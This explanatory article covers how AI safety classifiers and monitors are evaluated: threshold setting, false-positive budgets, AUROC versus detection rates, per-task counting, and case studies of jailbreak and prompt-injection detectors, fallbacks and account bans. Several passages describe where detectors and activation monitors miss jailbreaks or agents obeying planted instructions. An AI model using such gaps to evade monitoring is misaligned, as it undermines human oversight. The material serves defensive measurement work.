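The developer then applies this threshold to a different set of harmless items and counts how many the classifier flags. Reusing the original set would tell the developer nothing new, because the method guarantees that the classifier flags 5% of it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors at thresholds chosen on the same harmless items used to test them, and points out that this makes all of them look more accurate than they are. The developer also runs harmful items through the classifier to find the detection rate at the same threshold. If a system has separate thresholds for blocking and escalation, the developer runs this test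 for each.

### Real users instead of test prompts

The harmless items also have to resemble what people will send. *Beyond AUROC* tested this on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Its four main detectors use signals inside the model, such as activations, instead of the prompt's wording. One, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. The researchers tested all four, plus a simple text-based detector, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on twelve families of attack.

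They first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts typed by real users, MTK's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%.

A sample of 200 sets a threshold only roughly, and chance alone could have raised the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Part of the reason is that MTK's harmless reference prompts also included some from Dolly. It therefore scored new Dolly prompts as unusually safe, which made the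 threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

The low threshold had also made the detector look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was 5.4%, close to the budget, but it caught only 57.0% of attacks. Pairing the 96.5% detection rate with the 5.4% false-positive rate would overstate the detector's performance, because the two figures come from different thresholds.

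A similar mismatch appeared in AI agents. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. After the agent had read such an instruction, monitors predicted from the agent's activations whether it would obey. Gao set thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. In the test, two of the monitors raised false alarms in 14 (18.7%) and 15 (20.0%) of 75 cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the thresholds, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

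Ordinary prose is especially unrepresentative of agent traffic, where a detector mostly processes records and confirmations that tools return. In Liu's tests, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

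Liu's results suggest that false-positive rates are easier to predict than detection rates, provided the test uses the right kind of text. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in one agent benchmark tended to do so in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation for detection rates, measured at a 1% false-positive rate, was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not on the attacks Liu tested it on.

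Harmless prompts about security are especially likely to cause false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own held-out data flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. They chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. But for the three detectors they trained, no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 together with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested LLM Guard, a toolkit that uses the same ProtectAI v2 classifier as Liu's study. On a set whose harmless prompts imitate attacks, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. On a more conventional set, it caught more attacks at both rates than the other detectors compared.

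A company can avoid much of this by testing on its own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured their system's refusal rate through a month-long shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. But live traffic is unlabeled, which matters most at the strictest thresholds. Suppose 0.1% of exchanges are harmful and the company is willing to block 0.01% of the harmless ones. The top 0.01% of all scores will then probably belong mostly to harmful exchanges, so a threshold set there would be far too strict. The company has to read the highest-scoring exchanges and remove the harmful ones before it calculates the threshold.

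A threshold also needs retesting when the system changes. When Shire and Kim retrained one detector with five random seeds, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Updating the underlying model can also degrade classifiers that read its activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), the AUROC of a monitor for private information fell by 0.13 to 0.15 after updates. Realigning the activations restored nearly all of that loss without new labels, but a restored AUROC doesn't show whether the old threshold still stays within its budget.

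### How a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate

As an area under a curve, AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Writing $d(f)$ for the detection rate at false-positive rate $f$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 d(f)\,df$$

A classifier that catches nothing until its false-positive rate exceeds 5%, and everything after that, has an AUROC of 0.95. So a classifier with an AUROC as high as 0.95 can catch nothing at a 5% false-positive budget, and one with an AUROC as high as 0.99 can catch nothing at a 1% budget.

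MTK came close to this extreme on Llama-2. *Beyond AUROC* reports an AUROC of 0.942 for one attack family, SAA, but a detection rate of only 11.4% at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive budget, where the actual false-positive rate was 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, MTK caught every SAA prompt. The attacks it missed at the first threshold scored just below it, but still higher than the great majority of harmless prompts. Because detection is complete from 7.6% onward, that part of the curve alone contributes 0.924 of the 0.942 AUROC.

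These scores have an AUROC of 0.942 however they are used. They would protect well against SAA as a first filter, where a 7.6% false-positive rate may be acceptable, but poorly as an automatic block.

The choice of detector can depend on the action too. These are averages over the twelve families on Llama-3:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at a 5% budget | Detection at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
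| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK does better at a 5% budget, but the probe catches more than twice as many attacks at 1%. The probe's 41.6% was the highest average for any internal detector at the 1% budget on any of the four models. On Llama-2, even the simple text-based detector, which flags strings of improbable words, caught more attacks than MTK at 1% (17.1% against 12.5%), although its average AUROC was 0.574, hardly better than chance. It recognised a few attack families, including SAA, very well and most others badly.

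A developer who discovers such a gap may try to close it with more examples. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then reset the threshold for the same 5% budget. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A single average over all attack families would have hidden both the gain and the loss on Llama-3.

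These percentages come from particular detectors and from models years behind those companies now deploy. Some families contain fewer than 50 prompts but count as much in the averages as families with 500. The researchers tested published attacks and did not include an attacker who adapted to the detector, so a determined adversary would probably evade it more often. Each detection rate is also a share of attack prompts, many of which might have failed anyway. The researchers read 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found only three with harmful content that someone could act on.

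In Gao's AgentDojo test, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at its 5% threshold, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. The results differ partly because the AUROC compares single attempts at a task, while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts. With so few cases, a true detection rate as high as 9% could also have resulted in no detections. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support. Even a 9% detection rate would be of little use for stopping an agent.

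Gao found better results in two other analyses. At thresholds intended to give a 5% false-positive rate, monitors that combined activations with text features caught 64.2% of high-stakes requests and predicted 71.9% of a model's refusals. Monitors that used text features alone caught 37.8% and predicted 61.3%. Activation monitors can therefore be useful at low false-positive rates, although both analyses were retrospective and the monitored models were small in all four of Gao's settings.

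Training for a higher AUROC can make the detection rate worse, because a model can raise its AUROC by better ranking items that will never trigger an action. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to maximise only the part of the area under the curve below a 10% false-positive rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test data. In a version aimed at 5%, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. Liu found the opposite pattern with a detector called Sheltron. Giving it the user's request as well as the tool output raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may not have been suited to it.

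AUROC is still worth reporting because it helps explain why a detection rate is low. On Llama-3, MTK and the linear probe both caught almost no SAA attacks at a 5% budget. MTK's AUROC for the family was 0.918, so the attacks generally scored above most harmless prompts, and a somewhat looser threshold might catch them. The probe's AUROC was 0.586, so it could barely separate the attacks from harmless prompts at any threshold and would need different training. AUROC also uses every score, whereas one case among 38 moves the detection rate by almost three percentage points. That makes AUROC reasonable for comparing early versions of a classifier, before anyone has decided what its alerts will do. *Beyond AUROC* recommends keeping it as a complementary measure of ranking, alongside detection rates for each attack family at stated budgets.

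### Messages, steps and whole tasks

A false-positive rate also depends on the unit, meaning what the developer counts as one case. Suppose a monitor checks every step of an agent's task and wrongly flags a harmless step with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance that $n$ harmless steps all pass is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

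If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, Gao calculates that it would interrupt 22.6% of harmless five-step tasks, 40.1% of ten-step tasks and 64.2% of twenty-step tasks. To keep the rate for ten-step tasks at 5%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of steps.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, since a task with one odd-looking file may have several. Without assuming independence, the false-positive rate per task can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). It is $p$ if false alarms always occur together, so that either every step in a task is flagged or none is, and $np$ if no task has more than one false alarm. At 5% per step and ten steps, the range is 5% to 50%. More data on single steps won't narrow it, so the developer has to count false alarms by task.

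Liu did so for 97 AgentDojo tasks with 339 harmless tool outputs, about 3.5 per task, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The last column below shows the result of the formula for independent errors, assuming 3.5 outputs per task.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Tasks blocked if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |
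| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs of these four but blocked fewer tasks than PIGuard or ProtectAI v2, because its false alarms were more concentrated in the same tasks. ProtectAI v1's 12 false alarms fell in 12 different tasks, the most that 12 false alarms can block. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate here, but it would have ranked the detectors in the wrong order.

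The unit to count depends on the action an alert triggers. If a wrong block makes a coding agent retry once, the rate per tool call is a sensible measure. If an alert ends the whole task, as Liu assumes, the rate per task reflects what users experience. For an account suspension, the unit is the account. If errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 would flag 9.5% of harmless users who send 1,000 messages each. A company that suspended accounts after a single flag would therefore need a far lower error rate per message than one that only blocked the message.

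Longer tasks also give a monitor more chances to catch harm, but only if the harm appears more than once. If an attacker's instruction appears in only one of twenty tool outputs, the monitor has one chance to detect it and could raise a false alarm on any of the other nineteen.

The number of attempts matters in the same way. For AgentDojo cases, Gao counts a false alarm if any safe attempt among the ten sets off the monitor, which suits a system that retries tasks. Gao also recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At a 5% budget, a monitor that used only visible text detected 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are small, but a drop is plausible because a case with ten attempts has ten chances to produce a high score on a safe attempt, so the threshold has to rise.

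The solution is to set the threshold on whole tasks from the start, by taking the highest score within each harmless task and applying the quantile to those scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, did the equivalent for a monitor that reads an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. Its false-alarm rate per sequence stayed within the set limit on maths problems and on two sets of harmful exchanges. It caught close to 100% of harmful sequences where the researchers used a scoring model trained for that kind of data, and below 80% where they used a general safety classifier.

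*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also sets thresholds on whole runs, to warn that an agent is about to fail its task. With false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs, its monitor warned of 56.1% to 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Some simpler monitors caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts came just before the run ended. Such an alert would count as a detection in a per-task rate and would suffice for a log, but it would come too late for a block.

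In both studies, the data for setting thresholds came from the same sources as the data for testing them, so the results confirm that counting whole sequences works when traffic stays the same. They are consistent with the failures on ToxicChat and AgentDojo, where the traffic changed.

### The smallest sample that can certify a threshold

Even with the right unit and the right traffic, the quantile method often exceeds its false-positive budget. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and chose a threshold for each so that at most 5% of its harmless items scored higher. About half of the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate above 5%, because a sample's quantile is an estimate that is as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high.

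Their remedy is a stricter threshold, chosen so that the chance of going over the budget is itself small, usually 5%. This requires a minimum number of harmless items. Let $q$ be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless traffic exceeds. A threshold breaks the budget if it lies below $q$. The strictest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest score, and that lies below $q$ only if every item in the sample does. Each item does so with probability 0.95, so for $n$ independent items the chance is $0.95^n$. To bring it down to 5%:

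$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The minimum is therefore 59. With 58 items, the chance of breaking the budget is still 5.1%. Stricter budgets need much larger samples:

| False-positive budget | Harmless items needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A developer could certify a loose threshold for escalation with a small sample but need tens of thousands of examples to certify a threshold for automatic blocking. If a report gives one sample size for the whole classifier, readers can't tell which thresholds that sample supports.

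The minimum is also wasteful. With 59 items the threshold sits at the highest harmless score, where the true false-positive rate averages only 1.7%, so the classifier misses harm that the budget would have allowed it to catch. A larger sample permits a lower threshold. If the developer uses the $r$-th highest of $n$ scores, the chance of breaking a budget $\alpha$ is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

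and the developer picks the largest $r$ that keeps this below 5%. At a 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score from 100 harmless cases and the twelfth-highest from 372.

The items have to be independent, so many data sets are effectively smaller than they look. Gao's fourth setting used web tasks in customer-management software. The test runs contained 2,237 steps, but variations on one task are not independent, and Gao had only 23 distinct harmless task templates for setting thresholds, too few even for a 10% budget. Gao therefore set no threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, and Gao warns against presenting this as a success.

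A developer needs less data for a weaker guarantee, that the false-positive rate is at most 5% when averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ harmless items, a new harmless item will exceed it with probability $1/(n+1)$, because the new item is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ items. A sample of 19 is therefore enough. Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee and found that the average kind caught more harm on maths problems, as expected from a looser threshold. It seems adequate for logging, where an unlucky sample uses some extra storage. The stricter guarantee is easier to justify for blocking, because the company has only one sample and its users are affected by whatever threshold that sample produces.

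The same arithmetic applies to misses, where data is usually scarcer. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a test for mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Certifying that the test misses at most 5% of patients would take 59 patients held out from training, but the data set contained 31. An AI company likewise has plenty of harmless conversations but few real attempts to build a weapon. It can write its own attacks to fill the gap, but a certificate based on those covers only similar attacks. To find out what real users get past the classifier, the company has to sample traffic that the classifier didn't flag.

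## Measuring blocks, fallbacks and account sanctions

A company often blocks an answer, switches a user to a weaker model or limits an account before anyone has reviewed the case. If the classifier was wrong, the company won't find out unless the user complains or someone checks for mistakes. The available measurements depend on the action.

| | Block | Fallback | Account sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
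| Harmless users affected | People whose harmless requests get no answer | People who get weaker answers, including any that follow the flagged request | Everyone who loses access, including colleagues on a shared account |
| Harm stopped | Dangerous help the model would otherwise have given | The difference between the two models' help | Misuse prevented, minus whatever the person does from another account |
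| Delay | How much of the answer the user had already read | The same | Time from the first violation to the sanction |
| How a mistake comes to light | A sample of blocked requests | A sample of switched conversations | Appeals and a sample of sanctioned accounts |
| How the user recovers | Rewords or retries | Switches back | Appeals, or waits for the sanction to expire |

Measuring how much harm a safeguard stops requires comparing the same system with and without it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude. Adding classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The guarded model therefore resisted more than 95% of the prompts, but Claude would have refused 14% of them anyway. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. The two percentages are almost the same here, but a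 model that refused 90% of attacks by itself would still resist 90% with a useless classifier added.

A block can also come too late, because many classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it and the user is reading it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, so a flag on the last line of a weapon recipe counted as much as one on the first. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. The share of harmful exchanges stopped before the user had read anything useful would be a better measure of a block, though harder to collect.

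### Why appeals undercount wrongful blocks

Appeals look like a convenient source of error rates, because users point out the mistakes themselves. But a wrongful block appears in the statistics only if the user notices it, decides to complain and wins. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, half of the users realise that a safeguard was responsible, 4% of those appeal, and the company sides with 80% of them:

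$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.8 = 16$$

The company would see 16 mistakes out of 1,000. These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect losses at each step.

Users may not notice a fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company began rerouting suspicious requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a message when this happened. Other users could find out which model had answered from their request logs, but they had little reason to check if the answer was only slightly worse.

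Even users who see a notice may not know what triggered the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*, the classifiers on those two models check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a fallback in a user's conversation.

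Complaining also takes effort, and users often have an easier option. A user who loses one answer can reword the question. Developers who temporarily lose access to OpenAI's cyber models can contact support to get it back before a seven-day period ends, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, but some will wait instead. People have much more reason to appeal a permanent ban than a single blocked answer, so a company may receive more appeals against bans even if it makes far more mistakes with blocks.

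The share of appeals that succeed is not a substitute for an error rate. If 60% of appeals succeed, the share of all blocks that were wrong could be much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It could also be higher if most harmless users give up while determined attackers appeal.

A company can avoid these problems by having people read a random sample of what the classifier blocked. That requires keeping the text for a while, which some business customers pay to avoid. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, and said one reason was to identify false positives. Appeals are still useful for restoring access and for finding kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

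### Refusal rates in Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards that block answers automatically. They include the weapons probe that Cunningham and colleagues built. The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate the classifiers' training data.

Adding the 2025 version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate on real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured this on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. People usually quote the figure as the refusal rate itself.

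Anthropic tested robustness separately through red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard so that its developers can fix it. In one exercise, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Quoting the 3,000 hours with the 0.38% would therefore combine one system's robustness with another's refusal rate. Anthropic later opened a newer version to the public for a week, and one of the 339 participants who passed at least one level found a universal jailbreak.

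In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for the successor system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system. However, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the new system refuses about a third less than that. Most of the 87% drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, different traffic or chance in the sample of 5,000.

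| System | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a row | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system (a probe, then a probe and classifier combined) | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

In the third system, the intermediate design, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier instead of refusing it. The system refused 0.036% of all queries, or about one in 280 of those that reached the second classifier. In the final system, the first classifier passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

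#### A flag rate is not a false-positive rate

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. The false-positive rate depends on how many:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times (1 - \text{precision})}{1 - \text{base rate}}$$

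A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. Suppose reviewers read 400 refused queries and find that 300 were harmless. Precision is then 25%, and the false-positive rate is about 0.0375%. If only 40 were harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.005%. Harmful queries are so rare that the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, so treating the flag rate as the false-positive rate overstates how often the classifier refuses harmless queries. That is a fairly safe mistake when estimating how many harmless users the classifier will affect. But the company still needs the precision to decide, for example, whether a refusal is strong enough evidence to suspend an account.

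The flag rate also doesn't measure misses, so the red-teaming results matter. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, or 0.005 per thousand. Their "detection rate" measures how often red-teamers found a weakness, not how often the classifier caught a harmful request.

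The final system's rate of vulnerabilities is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about 15% of the time. That calculation treats every attempt as independent, but one skilled person may make thousands of related attempts, which makes the comparison even less certain. Red-teamers also spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which is decent evidence that it is hard to break. No single accuracy figure can combine 0.05% of ordinary queries with one vulnerability in 198,000 attacks, because they count different things in different populations.

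### Fallbacks in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

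Compared with 0.05%, this looks like a hundredfold increase in false alarms. But the two figures have very little in common.

| | Successor to Constitutional Classifiers | Claude Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.05% | Under 5% |
| Action | Refusal | Fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Unit | Query | Session |
| Subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation |
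| Setting | Shadow deployment | Early data on Fable sessions |

The difference between counting requests and counting sessions could alone account for much of the gap. If a session contains 20 requests and flags are independent, a classifier that flags 0.05% of requests triggers in about 1% of sessions. If 5% of 20-request sessions contain a fallback, the classifiers could be flagging as few as 0.25% of requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the safeguards as firing about 5% of the time on a user's queries. A 5% rate per session would imply that rate per query only if the classifiers flagged every request in the affected sessions, or if each session contained a single request.

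The subjects differ even more. The older classifiers look for a narrow set of weapons questions that hardly any ordinary user asks. At launch, Fable 5 triggered a fallback on most biology and chemistry requests, which include questions from students, patients and doctors. Such a broad rule would likely trigger more often, however accurately the classifier applied it.

A fallback disrupts the user's work less than a refusal does. According to the LessWrong commentary, the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time is using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with imperfect safeguards, at least for the average user, but it is much weaker for a biologist, who might get Opus for nearly every request.

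Even a report on Fable 5 alone should give accuracy separately for each action. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, explains that a flag led to an automatic fallback in Anthropic's own apps, but to a refusal for developers who connected to the model directly, unless they had turned the fallback on. The same false positive could give one person a somewhat worse answer and break another's product. A fallback can also outlast the request that caused it. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may flag the conversation again if it still contains the original request. The number of answers from the weaker model can therefore be much larger than the number of alerts.

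How much harm a fallback prevents depends on what the weaker model can do. In Anthropic's tests of the cybersecurity classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on the test tasks when flagged requests were blocked, but performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks with the fallback switched on. The same alerts therefore remove all of the model's help when they trigger a block, but only Fable's advantage over Opus when they trigger the fallback. The blocking tests didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards, so Anthropic again relied on red-teaming for that. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

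### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards two months later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier to allow more harmless requests, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, which by then went to the newer Opus 5.

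The announcement is much less specific about detection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, meaning content useful for both medicine and weapons, but it did not publish a detection rate for the old or the new version. The drop in fallbacks can't fill this gap. Suppose 10,000 biology requests used to fall back each day and 100 of them were harmful. After an 85% cut, 1,500 fall back:

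| | Before | After, if detection holds | After, if detection collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful requests among them | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless requests among them | 9,900 | 1,400 | 1,480 |

The number of fallbacks could fall by the same amount whether detection of harmful requests held up or collapsed, and harmless users would hardly notice the difference. Anthropic could also have cut fallbacks by 85% by raising the old classifier's threshold. It retrained the classifier instead, and says the new version is better at separating harmless from dual-use requests, so a collapse in detection seems unlikely. To show this, Anthropic could run the same set of harmful requests through both versions and publish both detection rates. It might have good reasons to keep a detailed list of misses private, since that would help attackers, but an overall rate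 would reveal much less.

In the announcement, Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules. A vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus is inside that scope, so a fallback is correct by this definition even though the researcher means no harm and gets a worse answer. To measure the effect on harmless users, a developer has to label the user's purpose as well as the topic, which is often difficult because people with bad intentions can pose as researchers. To address this, Anthropic verifies organisations and gives them models with looser safeguards, so the error rate also depends on who has passed verification.

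According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards on that newer model still trigger fallbacks to less capable models for many cybersecurity and biology queries.

### Benchmark scores with and without fallbacks

Independent testers of Fable 5 had to decide how to score flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. They could credit Fable 5, since a customer with fallback switched on would have received the correct answer, or mark the question as failed, because Fable 5 had not answered it.

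The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 alone.

Vals AI, another testing company, published scores both ways:

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals marked as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
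| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell from second place to 94th. The safeguards made almost no difference on most of the tasks in the index, so a reader who saw only the overall score would miss their large effect on science.

The science scores also give a rough measure of how often the safeguards triggered. The score fell by about 38 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered at least that share of the questions in Fable's place. The classifiers therefore flagged at least 38% of these exam questions, which were presumably all harmless, but triggered in under 5% of ordinary sessions. Vals AI also reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results predate the August update and come from questions chosen to be hard, so they don't apply to everyday use. But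 they reflect what a scientist would have experienced in June much better than the 5% figure does.

The right score depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot needs the score with fallbacks, ideally broken down by subject. A developer whose software stops when the model refuses needs the score that counts refusals as failures. A safety researcher can't use either score to determine what the underlying model can do if someone gets past the classifiers.

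### Requests, accounts and organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's rerouting of suspected cyber requests resembles Anthropic's fallbacks, but at first it applied mostly to whole accounts. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. It expected the rerouting to affect a "very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

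The change of unit matters because a sanction on an account also affects its harmless requests. Suppose a developer sends 500 requests in a week, and a classifier wrongly flags the first as an attempted hack. The developer gets one weaker answer if the fallback applies only to the flagged request, but could get 500 if it applies to the whole account. The false-positive rate per request would be the same in both cases if the company counted only the original alert.

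When developers connect directly to its cyber models, OpenAI may now temporarily suspend a single user, after human review and warnings, or a whole organisation if it doesn't supply user identifiers. For organisations whose data it doesn't retain, OpenAI also returns errors on individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

An error rate per alert can leave out the greatest harm from such a sanction. For example, a business might have 2,000 users, one of whom is trying to write malware. The classifier correctly flags that person, and OpenAI withdraws access from the whole business because it has no identifiers for individual users. The classifier has made no mistake, but 1,999 harmless people can't use the model for up to a week. OpenAI would need to count the people who lost access as well as the correct alerts. It says that legitimate security work may occasionally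 trigger the safeguards and that it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. That portion could still include a few entire organisations.

### Account bans and police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

Bans and police referrals at OpenAI begin with an automated alert but usually involve human judgement. OpenAI says trained reviewers examine flagged accounts, ban those that break its rules and pass more serious cases on for deeper investigation. It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

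OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it met only the standard for a ban. The user was later named as the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), staff had considered telling the police but decided against it.

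The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had a system for catching banned people who return, but that the company discovered the suspect's second account only after the suspect's name became public. A company that measures bans by the number of accounts it closes would count this one as a success. To measure how much harm its bans prevent, it would have to estimate how many banned people return and what they do next.

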